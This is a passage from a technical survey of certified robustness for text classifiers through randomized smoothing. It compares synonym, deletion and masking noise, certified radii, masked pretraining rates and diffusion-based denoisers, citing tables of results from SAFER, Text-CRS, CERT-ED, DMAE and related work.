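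Using BERT, a stronger base classifier, raised certified accuracy on IMDB to 87.4%, although Ye and colleagues trained only the top layer on the noisy text and left the rest of BERT unchanged. BERT's pretrained features evidently remain useful under synonym noise with little adaptation. The noise is also gentler than heavy masking, since most replacements keep some of the original meaning. An ordinary BERT classifier classified 91% of unaltered reviews correctly, but only 20.1% under the TextFooler attack.

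The main alternative at the time was interval bound propagation, which computes the range of possible values at each layer of a network and so only works for certain architectures. With the same kind of small network, it certified 79.7% of IMDB reviews, 1.4 points below SAFER, but a gap that small could be chance in a test of 1,250 reviews. On Amazon product reviews with five possible labels, SAFER certified 24.9% and interval bound propagation 14.0%, a gap too large to be chance.

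Ye and colleagues write that noisy training can improve on standard training, but they report no results for a base classifier trained without noise. So the 87.4% doesn't show how much noisy training contributed.

### Separate noise for each operation in Text-CRS

Text-CRS trains one classifier for each type of edit. Each time, it converts the words to vectors with a frozen layer, applies the noise, and trains the classifier on the result. Smoothing later uses the same noise.

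For synonym swaps, Zhang and colleagues' Text-CRS replaces SAFER's uniform choice with one that favours close synonyms. The probability falls in steps down the list of synonyms, and the last one is about 150 times less likely than the original word. Certified accuracy was higher than SAFER's in 17 of the 18 combinations of dataset, model and noise level, usually by one to four points. The comparison is loose because the results table doesn't fix a radius and the two certificates measure different things. SAFER's covers all listed synonyms of every word, whereas Text-CRS's adds up how far down the list each swap goes.

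Under that measure, longer synonym lists again give a larger radius. Suppose the right label has a vote share of 0.95 and the other label 0.05. The formula in Text-CRS then certifies a total of 23 steps with 50 synonyms per list and 115 steps with 250. A total of 115 steps is enough to swap 28 words for their fourth-closest synonyms.

For reordering, the program divides the positions into groups and shuffles the words within each group. For deletion, it shuffles the whole text and blanks each word with a fixed probability by replacing its vector with zeros. For insertion, it shuffles the whole text and adds Gaussian noise to every number in every vector, because no list of replacements could cover every word that might be inserted. The table gives certified accuracy for BERT on 500 IMDB reviews. An ordinary BERT classifier scored 91.5% on unaltered reviews.

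| Operation | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution (50, 100 or 250 synonyms) | 89.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Reordering (groups of a quarter, half or all of the text) | 92.2% | 92.4% | 91.8% |
| Insertion (standard deviation 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5) | 90.8% | 88.4% | 84.0% |
| Deletion (30%, 50% or 70% of words) | 91.4% | 90.2% | 89.2% |

Shuffling barely lowers accuracy, so a classifier trained on shuffled reviews can apparently classify sentiment from the words alone, without their order. Synonym noise at its highest level lowers accuracy the most, even though it fills every position with a related word. A list of 250 words related to "good" may well include words that reviewers use for mediocre films, and nothing in the input shows the classifier which words were changed, whereas a blank shows where a word is missing.

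Strong Gaussian noise created a different problem. Zhang and colleagues found that the models barely learned anything at high noise levels, and they developed three training aids:

- They shifted the noise in each dimension so that its mean matched the average of the word vectors there, instead of zero.
- For an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, they added two layers that learn to restore the clean vectors from the noisy ones before classification. This raised average accuracy by about 10%.
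- For BERT, they first trained with weak noise (a standard deviation of 0.1) and then continued from those weights with the strong noise.

The last of these raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 50%, which is chance with two labels, to 84% at a noise standard deviation of 1.5. Both runs used the same architecture, data and target noise level, so the noisy vectors must have contained enough information, but the model hadn't learned to use it when trained from the usual starting weights. Only the insertion models used these aids in the reported experiments.

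It is hard to tell which inserted words the certified distance covers. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, at a radius of 2 in BERT's vector space, the model withstands about 53% of random insertions when the new word is one of the five nearest to a given word, and 11% when it is one of the 50 nearest. An attacker who can insert any word has far more than 50 to choose from.

### Random deletion in CERT-ED

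CERT-ED deletes each word independently with a fixed probability, the deletion rate, so the number of remaining words varies between copies of the text. The base classifier, a RoBERTa model, receives a short string of words in their original order, with nothing marking where words were deleted. Mask removal gives a language model the same kind of input by deleting the [MASK] tokens before classification.

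This noise covers insertions as well as substitutions. If an attacker inserts a word, every copy from which the noise deletes that word could also have come from the original text. RanMASK's counting argument does not work for insertions because they change the number of words and shift every later word.

For two labels, the main theorem in CERT-ED reduces to a familiar condition. With deletion rate q, the label survives any d edits if

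p − (1 − q^d) ≥ 0.5

The expression in brackets is the overlap probability for independent deletion, so the thresholds are nearly the same as for masking. At 90% deletion with a vote share of 0.9, the label stays the same under up to four edits of any kind.

Some attacks are weaker than the worst case. Under the same settings, the bounds in CERT-ED certify five insertions against an attacker who can only insert words, and 15 deletions against one who can only delete them. Deletions are easier to withstand because the noise has already removed those words from many of the copies the classifier voted on.

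Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each deletion rate and tested it on five datasets. The table gives accuracy and the median certified radius for four of them. AG News and IMDB are the topic and sentiment tasks described earlier, Spam-assassin contains spam and legitimate emails, and SatNews contains satirical and genuine news articles. The last column gives the radius limit, calculated from the condition above.

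| Deletion rate | AG News (38 words) | IMDB (231 words) | Spam-assassin (228 words) | SatNews (385 words) | Radius limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.8%, 0 | 94.3%, 0 | 98.2%, 0 | 95.0%, 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 94.6%, 1 | 93.0%, 1 | 98.2%, 1 | 95.0%, 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 93.3%, 2 | 89.6%, 1 | 97.8%, 3 | 95.6%, 2 | 3 |
| 90% | 91.7%, 3 | 88.3%, 2 | 97.8%, 6 | 93.2%, 5 | 6 |
| 95% | 87.8%, 3 | 85.6%, 3 | 97.8%, 10 | 92.1%, 8 | 13 |
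| 99% | 25.1%, 0 | 68.0%, 6 | 84.2%, 25 | 85.8%, 16 | 68 |

None of these medians exceeds the limit, unlike several of RanMASK's original ones. Huang and colleagues also reran RanMASK with the same model and training settings. On AG News they obtained medians of two words at 80% masking and four at 90%, compared with the three and five that Zeng and colleagues had reported. The apparent error in the RanMASK procedure would produce this difference of exactly one word at both rates. The paper doesn't mention the shortcut for β, but the rerun may still have used it.

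At 90% deletion, the spam classifier reaches the radius limit on at least half of the emails, so a better base classifier couldn't raise the median at this rate. At 99%, an average email keeps only two or three words, and the median radius rises to 25. By the condition above, a radius of 25 requires a vote share of only about 0.72, while a perfect classifier would certify 68 edits. A more accurate base classifier would therefore make the most difference in the bottom row.

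At 99% deletion, accuracy on AG News falls to 25%, the level of guessing among four topics, because the texts are so short. About two-thirds of the copies of a 38-word news item contain no words, and the base classifier has to give all the empty copies the same label. Even at 95% deletion, about 14% of the copies are empty. Their votes are always wrong for three of the four topics, which lowers the highest possible radius from 13 to 8. RanMASK avoids empty copies by fixing the number of visible words.

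### Deleting words compared with masking them

On longer texts, deletion generally worked better than masking. The difference was clearest on IMDB at a noise rate of 95%, where the deletion model labelled 85.6% of reviews correctly and the masked model exactly 50%. The masked model must have failed to learn, as BERT did under strong Gaussian noise, because a masked copy contains all the information in a deleted one, which can be made by dropping the [MASK] tokens. Huang and colleagues suggest that too many mask tokens confuse the model. At this noise rate, a 231-word review has about 12 visible words among more than 200 masks, far more masking than in RoBERTa's pretraining.

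Results by text length support this. At a 90% rate, masking lowered accuracy by 5.2 points on the shortest quarter of IMDB reviews and 7.6 points on the longest, while deletion lowered it by 5.8 and 2.2 points. Part of the difference on long reviews may come from RoBERTa's 512-token limit. Deletion can bring a very long review below the limit, while masking leaves it at full length, so the end gets cut off.

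Shorter inputs also reduce training time. On AG News, noisy training at 90% deletion took 100 passes over the data, compared with 65 for an ordinary classifier, but each pass took less than half as long. Training took about 6.4 hours in total on one A100 graphics card, versus 9.3 hours for ordinary fine-tuning and 13.9 hours for masked fine-tuning.

In tests with attack programs, the deletion model resisted word swaps better than the masked model but did worse against some insertion attacks, even though only the deletion model's certificate covers insertions. On AG News, accuracy under TextFooler was 56.1% with deletion and 48.5% with masking. Under Clare, an attack that can replace, insert and merge words, it was 67.9% with deletion and 77.3% with masking. Huang and colleagues attribute the Clare result to speed. They stopped any attack that reached ten minutes and counted it as a failure.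 Because the deletion model answers faster, Clare made 8,891 queries per text against it and 4,253 against the masked model. That explanation is plausible, but only a test with equal numbers of queries would settle it.

CERT-ED doesn't include Text-CRS in these comparisons. Huang and colleagues converted Text-CRS's insertion and deletion certificates into numbers of words and got a radius of zero for any text of more than two words that fills the model's input. Text-CRS limits the total number of positions that words may move. If an attacker deletes the first word of a 43-word text, the other 42 words each move up one place and the blank moves 42 places to the end. The total is 84 positions, but Text-CRS can certify at most 43, even with a perfect base classifier.

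For deletion, this limitation comes more from the theorem than from the training or the noise. Text-CRS shuffles the entire text at random in this setting, and a random shuffle of a reordered text has the same distribution as a random shuffle of the original, so moving words can't change the vote shares. A theorem that used this fact could certify some deletions with the same trained classifier. Insertions are harder to certify. The largest change to the vectors that Text-CRS certifies is smaller than the distance between some pairs of words, so it can't cover the insertion of an arbitrary word.

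### A deletion rate that depends on length

CERT-ED's results suggest that accuracy depends mainly on the number of words left, while the radius depends on the deletion rate. At 95% deletion, a typical AG News item keeps two words, and the smoothed classifier's accuracy is 87.8%. At 99% deletion, a typical SatNews article keeps four words, and accuracy is similar at 85.8%. But the median radius is 3 for AG News and 16 for SatNews. A single deletion rate for texts of all lengths therefore either leaves too few words in short texts or deletes too few from long ones.

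AdaptDel varies the deletion rate with the text. The basic version sets the rate from the number of words alone. A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts inputs into bins and tunes the rates on data. Deleting a larger share of longer texts could raise their radius limits. For example, a rule that leaves four words on average would delete 90% of a 40-word text and 99% of a 400-word text. If the rate stayed fixed under attack, the radius limits would be about 6 and 68, respectively.

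But an attacker who inserts or deletes words changes the text's length, and therefore the deletion rate. Suppose the rule deletes 80% of a 40-word text and 81% of a 41-word text. After one insertion, shorter copies become slightly more likely and longer ones slightly less likely. Each additional word a copy keeps lowers its probability relative to the original by about 6%. An attacker could gain from this if the base classifier is right mostly on the longer copies.

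Huang and colleagues account for this by assuming the worst case. They know the vote share on the original text but not which copies received the correct label, so they assign the correct votes to the copies that lose the most probability under the new rate, in order of length, until the total matches the known vote share. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items under a limit on their total weight. Solving it gives a lower bound on the vote share after the attack. When the rate depends only on length, the bound is the same for all altered texts that have the same length and share the same number of words with the original, so the program only has to check combinations of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

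To match the training noise to such a rule, the training program would look up each text's deletion rate before deleting any words. A mini-batch could then contain a short text with 80% of its words deleted and a long one with 98% deleted. One base classifier can handle all these rates because it receives only the remaining words and doesn't need to know the rate. If the rule leaves about the same number of words in each text, the inputs should be easier to learn from than the range of rates suggests.

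On four language tasks, Huang and colleagues report stronger certificates than earlier methods at the same certified accuracy, with little or no loss of accuracy on unaltered text. They report that the median number of altered texts a certificate covers increased by up to 30 orders of magnitude. The radius increased far less, because the number of possible texts grows extremely fast with the radius. In CERT-ED's results for long articles, each extra edit adds about seven orders of magnitude, since the attacker can choose among hundreds of positions and some 50,000 words. If AdaptDel counts texts in the same way, 30 orders of magnitude correspond to a radius four or five edits larger, which would still be a substantial gain over the median of 8 that CERT-ED reached on SatNews at 95% deletion.

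### Noise in the hidden layers: RSMI

Training on noise can also make a classifier harder to attack even when the method doesn't certify predictions against any number of word changes. Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) developed such a method, RSMI, in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*. It adds Gaussian noise to the outputs of the network's hidden layers during training. It also masks the words with the largest gradients, meaning those whose vectors would affect the model's output most if they changed slightly. An attacker would often pick these words.

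On IMDB, a BERT classifier trained this way was far more accurate under attack than one with ordinary fine-tuning. But RSMI's theorem only bounds changes to word vectors. Replacing a single word can move its vector a long way, so a bound on that distance doesn't limit how many words an attacker can change. The masks don't provide a limit on the number of words either, because their positions depend on the whole text, as in RanMASK's variant that masks improbable words more often.

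### Matched noise and the loss of accuracy

SAFER, Text-CRS and CERT-ED all train the base classifier on the noise that smoothing will apply. Huang and colleagues say this improves performance, but neither they nor Ye and colleagues publish results without such training. For synonym noise, the closest measurement is still that of CertDR's ranking model, where training on the noise recovered most of the loss. None of these papers tests whether the same holds for classifiers or for deleted words.

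Training can also fail when the noise is matched. Masked fine-tuning on IMDB at 95% masking and BERT's first attempt at strong Gaussian noise both used matched noise and ended at 50%. RanMASK's 49.6% on SST-2 at 90% masking might have a similar cause, although two visible words give a classifier much less evidence than the 12 left in an IMDB review. Starting from a model trained on weaker noise fixed this for BERT and would be easy to try with masks.

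When training does succeed, light noise often doesn't reduce accuracy. On SatNews, accuracy was 96.5% at 60% deletion and 94.2% for the ordinary classifier. The deletion rate at which accuracy starts to fall depends on the task. When deletion rose from 80% to 95%, the spam classifier lost no accuracy and its median radius more than tripled, while the IMDB classifier lost four points of accuracy and its median radius rose from one word to three.

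## Pretraining at high masking rates

RanMASK and the methods that followed it start from an existing encoder and add noise only during fine-tuning. Pretraining uses far more text than fine-tuning and needs no labels, so it could expose the model to many more noisy texts. BERT and RoBERTa learned from masked text during pretraining, but at a much lower masking rate than smoothing requires.

### How masked language modelling works

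BERT's pretraining task, *masked language modelling*, is to predict missing tokens from the rest of a passage. Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, describe the usual procedure. The training program selects 15% of the tokens in a passage at random. It replaces 80% of these with [MASK] and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. For each selected position, the model then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

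L = −Σ log p(original token | altered passage)

where the sum runs over the selected positions. The loss is low when the model gives the original tokens high probabilities. Some gaps are easy to fill, such as the one in "[MASK] Kong", while others depend on the whole passage. Before fine-tuning, the developer swaps the layer that predicts tokens for one that predicts labels.

In a 40-token passage, this procedure selects six tokens and replaces about five of them with [MASK], whereas smoothing at a 90% masking rate hides 36. The model is therefore pretrained on passages with about seven ordinary tokens per [MASK], but must classify copies with nine [MASK] tokens per visible token. Masking less during smoothing would reduce this mismatch, but it would also lower the maximum radius that can be certified, so useful certificates need rates of about 70% to 95%. BERT's developers chose 15% because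 they expected heavier masking to leave too little context to learn from.

### Does the encoder infer the hidden words?

Zeng and colleagues chose BERT-like models for RanMASK, arguing that these models can "implicitly recover information about the masked words". *RobustMask* gives much the same reason for using BERT to rank search results. RanMASK's results with RoBERTa are consistent with this claim but don't test it, because a test would have to compare RoBERTa with a similar model pretrained without masks and fine-tuned on the same masked texts.

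CERT-ED's results on IMDB count against the claim, at least for heavy masking. If the encoder were good at inferring hidden words, masking 95% of a review shouldn't have worked so much worse than deleting the same share of words.

Models also can't recover the exact masked tokens at these rates. Wettig and colleagues pretrained models at several masking rates and measured their *perplexity* on new text. A perplexity of 18 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. Perplexity was 17.7 at 15% masking, 69.4 at 40% and 1,141 at 80%. Even a model trained at 80% masking can't restore the missing tokens, so an encoder trained at 15% is unlikely to do so.

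A classifier may not need the missing words, though. If only "worthwhile" and "two" are visible in the review from the first section, nobody could reconstruct "spend" or "hours", but "positive" is still a good guess. Wettig and colleagues suggest that a heavily masked model learns mainly which words tend to occur near each other, and where. This could well help a base classifier recognise a topic or sentiment from four visible words. But a model can also learn word associations by predicting the next word, so this isn't an argument for masked pretraining in particular.

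### What studies of the pretraining rate measured

To find the best masking rate for pretraining, Wettig and colleagues trained models with 354 million parameters, the size of BERT-large, using only [MASK] as a replacement. They then fine-tuned and tested each model on intact text. The table gives the scores on four tasks. SST-2 is the film-review task used for RanMASK. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In CoLA, it judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in SQuAD, it answers a question about a passage.

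| Pretraining rate | SST-2 | MNLI | CoLA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 93.3 | 84.2 | 59.2 | 88.0 |
| 40% | 92.8 | 84.5 | 61.0 | 89.8 |
| 80% | 90.5 | 80.8 | 38.7 | 86.2 |
| No pretraining | 80.0 | 61.5 | 11.9 | 10.8 |

The model pretrained at 80% kept at least 95% of the 15% model's score on six of the nine tasks in the full comparison. The worst loss was on CoLA, where it kept only 65%. This loss would probably matter little for a base classifier used in smoothing, since heavy masking destroys most of a sentence's grammar.

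The best masking rate rose with model size, from 15% for 51 million parameters to 20% for 124 million and 40% for 354 million. The advantage of 40% over 15% largely disappeared when Wettig and colleagues trained the large models for longer.

These scores don't measure certified radius or accuracy on masked copies. The model pretrained with 15% masking beats the one pretrained with 80% masking by 2.8 points on intact SST-2 reviews, but the order could easily reverse when only two words per review are visible.

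Another of their experiments makes a reversal more plausible. Raising the masking rate normally removes more context and gives the model more tokens to predict from each passage. Wettig and colleagues separated these effects by making several copies of a passage and masking different tokens in each. With predictions fixed at 40% of the tokens, they reduced the share of masked tokens in each copy from 40% to 5%. The MNLI score rose from 84.5 to 86.9 and the SST-2 score from 92.8 to 93.9. So on intact text, the benefit of a higher rate came from the extra predictions, while the missing context lowered the scores. For smoothing, however, the main benefit may be learning to cope with missing context.

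There is some evidence on how well models pretrained with heavy masking work on lightly masked text. Wettig and colleagues tested whether their models preferred the grammatical sentence in pairs of nearly identical ones, masking one token at a time. The model pretrained at a masking rate of 80% kept about 90% of the 15% model's accuracy, despite never having seen such lightly masked text. Smoothing needs a model pretrained with light masking to work on heavily masked text, which is probably harder because each masked copy has so little context left.

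In a larger study, *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) came to similar conclusions about intact text. They pretrained models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters at masking rates of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and found no single best rate. Larger models tended to benefit from more masking, and higher rates worked better for search tasks at every model size. The highest rate they tested, 50%, is too low for smoothing to certify robustness to even one changed word.

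They also pretrained models to predict the next word instead of masked words. After fine-tuning on intact text, the masked models were generally better at classification. This supports the choice of a masked encoder, but besides seeing masks, these models could use the words on both sides of a gap during pretraining, while the next-word models could use only the words before it. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also found that a model trained first on next-word prediction and then briefly on masked text was less sensitive to the masking rate. The pretraining rate may therefore matter less for encoders built from next-word models.

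### DMAE: noisy pretraining for image classifiers

The closest test of pretraining for smoothing comes from images. In *Denoising Masked AutoEncoders Help Robust Classification*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2022) pretrained a network called DMAE on noisy, partly masked photographs and then used it as a base classifier.

The smoothing noise here is Gaussian and affects every pixel. The attacker may also change every pixel, and the radius r limits the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). For a vote share p and noise with standard deviation σ, the certified radius is

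r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

During pretraining, the program adds noise with σ = 0.25 to a photograph, cuts it into 196 square patches and removes 75% of them. An encoder processes the 49 remaining patches and their positions. A smaller network, the decoder, takes the encoder's output and a placeholder for each missing patch, and is trained to reconstruct the clean photograph. The loss covers all 196 patches, so the two networks must learn both to fill gaps and to remove noise. Wu and colleagues then discard the decoder, add a classification layer to the encoder and fine-tune it on noisy, labelled photographs with no missing patches.

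They compared DMAE with a system by Carlini and colleagues that removes the noise with a diffusion model before classification. The table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the best noise level for each radius.

| Base classifier | Parameters | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model and classifier | 857 million | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
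| DMAE, base size | 87 million | 69.6% | 57.9% | 47.8% | 35.4% | 22.5% |
| DMAE, large | 304 million | 73.6% | 64.6% | 53.7% | 41.5% | 27.5% |

The smaller DMAE has about a tenth of the parameters of the diffusion-based system and beats it at every radius except the smallest. The larger DMAE beats it at every radius, by up to 15.6 points.

Noisy pretraining accounts for only a small part of this lead. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a masked autoencoder (MAE), whose pretraining removes patches but adds no noise. They fine-tuned both networks with the ordinary classification loss alone, and separately with an added penalty for predictions that differ between noisy copies of the same photograph. The results below are for the base size at σ = 0.5.

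| Pretraining | Fine-tuning loss | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks only (MAE) | Ordinary | 72.2% | 61.8% | 51.5% | 37.7% |
| Masks and noise (DMAE) | Ordinary | 72.6% | 63.0% | 53.2% | 39.7% |
| Masks only (MAE) | With consistency penalty | 72.0% | 64.1% | 55.9% | 46.2% |
| Masks and noise (DMAE) | With consistency penalty | 73.0% | 64.8% | 57.9% | 47.8% |

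Adding noise to pretraining raised certified accuracy by 0.4 to 2.0 points, while the consistency penalty raised it by more than eight points at r = 1.5. With this penalty, even the network without noisy pretraining reached 46.2% at that radius, compared with 38.1% for the diffusion-based system. RanMASK's training has no such penalty, and adding one would take much less compute than pretraining a new encoder.

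Noisy pretraining mattered far more when Wu and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the classification layer. At σ = 0.25 and r = 0.5, certified accuracy was 13.3% without noise in pretraining and 45.3% with it. Fine-tuning the whole network on noisy photographs apparently teaches it most of what it would have learned from noisy pretraining.

If text behaves the same way, pretraining at 80% or 90% masking would add little to a model like RanMASK on AG News, where masked fine-tuning already works. It could help much more when a defender has few labels or can't change the weights, as with CR-UTP. It might also help when the model doesn't begin to learn during masked fine-tuning, as seems to have happened on IMDB at 95% masking.

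The analogy is loose, because DMAE matched the noise in pretraining to the smoothing noise but kept the masking rate at 75%. The experiments therefore don't show whether masking improves the certificate. With the consistency penalty, an earlier network of 26 million parameters without masked pretraining certified 34.0% of photographs at σ = 0.5 and r = 1.5, compared with 46.2% for the masked autoencoder, but the two networks also differ in size and architecture.

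DMAE's encoder might also suit text because it processes only the visible patches and their positions, without placeholders for the masked ones. Wettig and colleagues mention a text model by Liao and colleagues (2022) that adopts this approach and saves about a third of the pretraining compute. As a base classifier, an encoder of this kind might avoid the trouble RoBERTa had with more than 200 [MASK] tokens in a film review. The certificate for masking would still hold, because the visible words and their positions contain the same information as the masked copy.

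### Masked diffusion language models

A *masked diffusion language model* learns from text at every masking rate. For each passage, the training program draws a rate t between 0 and 1, masks each token with probability t, and trains the model to predict the masked tokens. In the simplest version, the loss for one passage is

L = −(1/t) Σ log p(original token | masked passage)

where the sum runs over the masked tokens. The factor 1/t compensates for lightly masked passages having fewer tokens to predict. To write new text, the model starts with nothing but [MASK] tokens and fills in a few at a time. It passes through every masking rate on the way, which is why its training has to cover them all.

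If the program draws t uniformly, a quarter of the passages have masking rates between 70% and 95%, the range needed for smoothing. According to Wettig and colleagues, Liao and colleagues (2020) had already trained a masked language model with a random rate for each passage, and the model performed better on later tasks and could also generate text.

A small experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that one model can handle a range of noise levels without losing much accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with smoothing at σ = 0.5, a network fine-tuned at σ = 0.25 classified 44.5% of images correctly, compared with 74.5% for a network fine-tuned at σ = 0.5. A third network, fine-tuned at random levels between 0 and 0.75, reached 75.6%. For text, a single model trained across masking rates could replace RanMASK's separate models for each rate. It would also suit a system like AdaptDel, which varies the noise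 with the length of the text.

A masked diffusion model could serve as a base classifier in two ways. A developer could add a label layer and fine-tune the model on masked texts, as in RanMASK. Or the system could append a fixed phrase such as "This review is [MASK]" to each masked copy and compare the probabilities the model gives "positive" and "negative". The certificate remains valid in both cases, since the added phrase doesn't depend on the input.

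*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* sets a precedent for images by using the diffusion model itself as the classifier. The method had to be extended to noisy images before it could be combined with smoothing. A text model that predicts the label as one more missing word wouldn't need this extension, because its training inputs already contain masks.

A short search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no masked diffusion language model used as a base classifier in this way. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a diffusion language model with smoothing, but only to restore the text before another model processes it.

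Training at the right masking rate may not be enough for short texts. At 90% masking, a 1,000-token passage keeps about 100 visible tokens, while a 40-word news item keeps four words. The same problem affects Wettig and colleagues' 80% model, which learned from 128-token passages with about 26 visible tokens. A model intended for short texts would also need to be pretrained on short passages.

### An experiment for text

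None of these studies measures how the masking rate used in pretraining affects certified radii for text. To measure this, researchers could pretrain the same architecture on the same data at 15%, 40% and 80% masking, and at random rates between 0% and 100%. They could also train a fifth model to predict the next word, to test the claim that masked pretraining specifically helps an encoder handle hidden words.

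The models should all predict the same number of tokens per passage. Otherwise, an advantage for the 80% model might come from its extra predictions and not from training with missing context. Keeping the number equal is easy, since the program can mask 80% of a passage and compute the loss on only some of the masked tokens.

Researchers would then fine-tune each model at smoothing rates of 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, using both small and large sets of labelled texts. AG News, SST-2 and IMDB would cover topic and sentiment classification on both short and long texts. A version fine-tuned only on unmasked text would show how much the pretraining contributes alone. If the DMAE results carry over, the pretraining rate should make a large difference for this version and a small one after masked fine-tuning on many labelled texts.

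The main results would be certified accuracy at each radius and median certified robustness, with β set to 1 so that the certificates are valid. Researchers should also publish the vote shares, because a median measured in whole words can stay the same even when the classifier improves.

Much of the pretraining may already be done, since Wettig and colleagues have released their models, and so have Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, including the ones trained only on next-word prediction. The released models don't all predict the same number of tokens per passage, but fine-tuning them on masked text would take little compute and would be a useful first test. If more pretraining were needed, Wettig and colleagues' training recipe requires only eight consumer graphics cards.

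## A separate denoiser in front of a fixed classifier

Noise training, masked pretraining and prompt search all require some control over the base classifier, which a defender may not have. A company may sell access to a classifier without revealing its weights, and a provider that has the weights may not want to maintain a second, noise-trained version. A separate denoiser leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans up each damaged copy before the classifier labels it. The certificate remains valid as long as the denoiser uses only the damaged copy as input.

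### Restoring pixels or preserving the label

The approach comes from image classification. Salman and colleagues trained a network D to remove Gaussian noise and placed it before a classifier whose weights they never changed. They compared two losses for training it. The first is the mean squared error between the denoised image and the clean one:

L = average of ‖D(x + δ) − x‖²

Here x is a clean image and δ is random noise. This loss trains the denoiser to get every pixel close to its original value, without using labels or a classifier.

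The second, the *stability loss*, ignores the pixels and compares labels:

L = average of CE(F(D(x + δ)), f(x))

Here f(x) is the label that the fixed classifier gives the clean image, and F(D(x + δ)) contains the probabilities it gives each label after denoising. The cross-entropy CE is low when the classifier gives its original label a high probability after denoising. The denoiser can therefore produce any image that the classifier still labels the same way.

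The stability loss led to higher certified accuracy but worse-looking pictures. The denoiser trained this way produced strange artifacts when given a very noisy photograph of an elephant, while the one trained on pixels did not. Training with the stability loss from scratch took too much computation on ImageNet, so Salman and colleagues trained on pixels first, then fine-tuned with the stability loss. This also worked better than training on pixels alone.

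The stability loss normally requires the classifier's weights, because the training program must calculate how each change to the denoised image affects the label. When they didn't have the weights, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser on other classifiers for the same task, and it still worked on the one they wanted to protect. They also put such denoisers in front of four commercial image services (from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai) and certified more of their 100 test photographs than they could without a denoiser.

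The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at three radii, with the best noise level for each radius. The last row is for the system discussed next.

| Base classifier | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50, no denoiser | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| With a denoiser trained on other classifiers | 31% | 12% | 4% |
| With a denoiser trained on this classifier | 33% | 14% | 6% |
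| ResNet-50 trained on noisy images | 52% | 39% | 29% |
| Off-the-shelf diffusion model and BEiT classifier | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% |

Salman and colleagues' denoiser makes an unusable base classifier usable, but training the classifier itself on noise works much better, especially at larger radii. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 41% with the denoiser and 45% with noise training.

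### A diffusion model that nobody trained for smoothing

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used an existing diffusion model and an existing classifier without training either. A diffusion model is an image generator trained to predict clean images from noisy ones at many noise levels. The researchers chose the level in the model's training schedule that matched the smoothing noise, ran the model once on each noisy copy, and passed the output to the classifier.

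Part of the improvement over Salman and colleagues comes from the classifier. BEiT labels 88.6% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly and is much larger than ResNet-50. The denoiser's contribution is easier to judge on CIFAR-10. With a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues certified 55.7% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with Salman and colleagues' 41%. The denoiser probably accounts for much of that gain, although the classifiers also differ. Switching to a larger classifier pretrained on more images raised the certified share to 63.0%.

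Carlini and colleagues trained several diffusion models on CIFAR-10 and measured how well a fixed classifier labelled the denoised images. On images with noise at σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained only at that noise level, 72.3% with one trained on the full range of levels, and 16.2% with one trained only at σ = 0.25. A denoiser can therefore fail badly on heavier noise than it was trained on. The same problem may arise for text, where the obvious denoiser is a BERT model that learned to fill in 15% of a passage and may do poorly when much more is masked.

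Denoising also left the images slightly different from the normal images the classifier was trained on. Fine-tuning the smaller CIFAR-10 classifier on denoised images raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8%, slightly more than the larger classifier achieved without fine-tuning. A defender who can fine-tune the classifier therefore has good reason to do so.

Diffusion models normally generate an image in many small steps, but Carlini and colleagues found that a single step worked better for classification. The single step gave blurry images that mostly stayed faithful to the original, while the full process gave sharp, realistic images with invented details, sometimes of a different object. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* also warns that errors accumulate over the steps. Much of the problem seems to come from the fresh noise that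 the usual process adds at each step, because a multi-step method without that noise beat the single step.

Even a single denoising step can add content that wasn't in the original when the noise is heavy. Carlini and colleagues suspect this is why their system certified only 13.1% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 3, while the best noise-trained classifier in their comparison certified 23.4%. DMAE, the image encoder with noisy pretraining, later also outperformed their system at large radii.

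Diffusion denoising remains a standard way to build base classifiers for images. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use it in two smoothed classifiers. The first sets a noise level for each image, and the second labels the image at that level. Both normally consist of an off-the-shelf diffusion model followed by a trained classifier. The certified radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, since an attacker could otherwise change the label by changing the noise level.

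### MaskPure: filling the gaps with BERT

MaskPure applies the same idea to text, with one BERT model to fill in the masked words and another to classify the completed texts. Gietz and Kalita based it on an earlier method by Li and colleagues, which used a single BERT model trained jointly on both tasks and had no certificate. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes that earlier method as a single-step relative of diffusion, with masking corresponding to adding noise and filling in the words to denoising.

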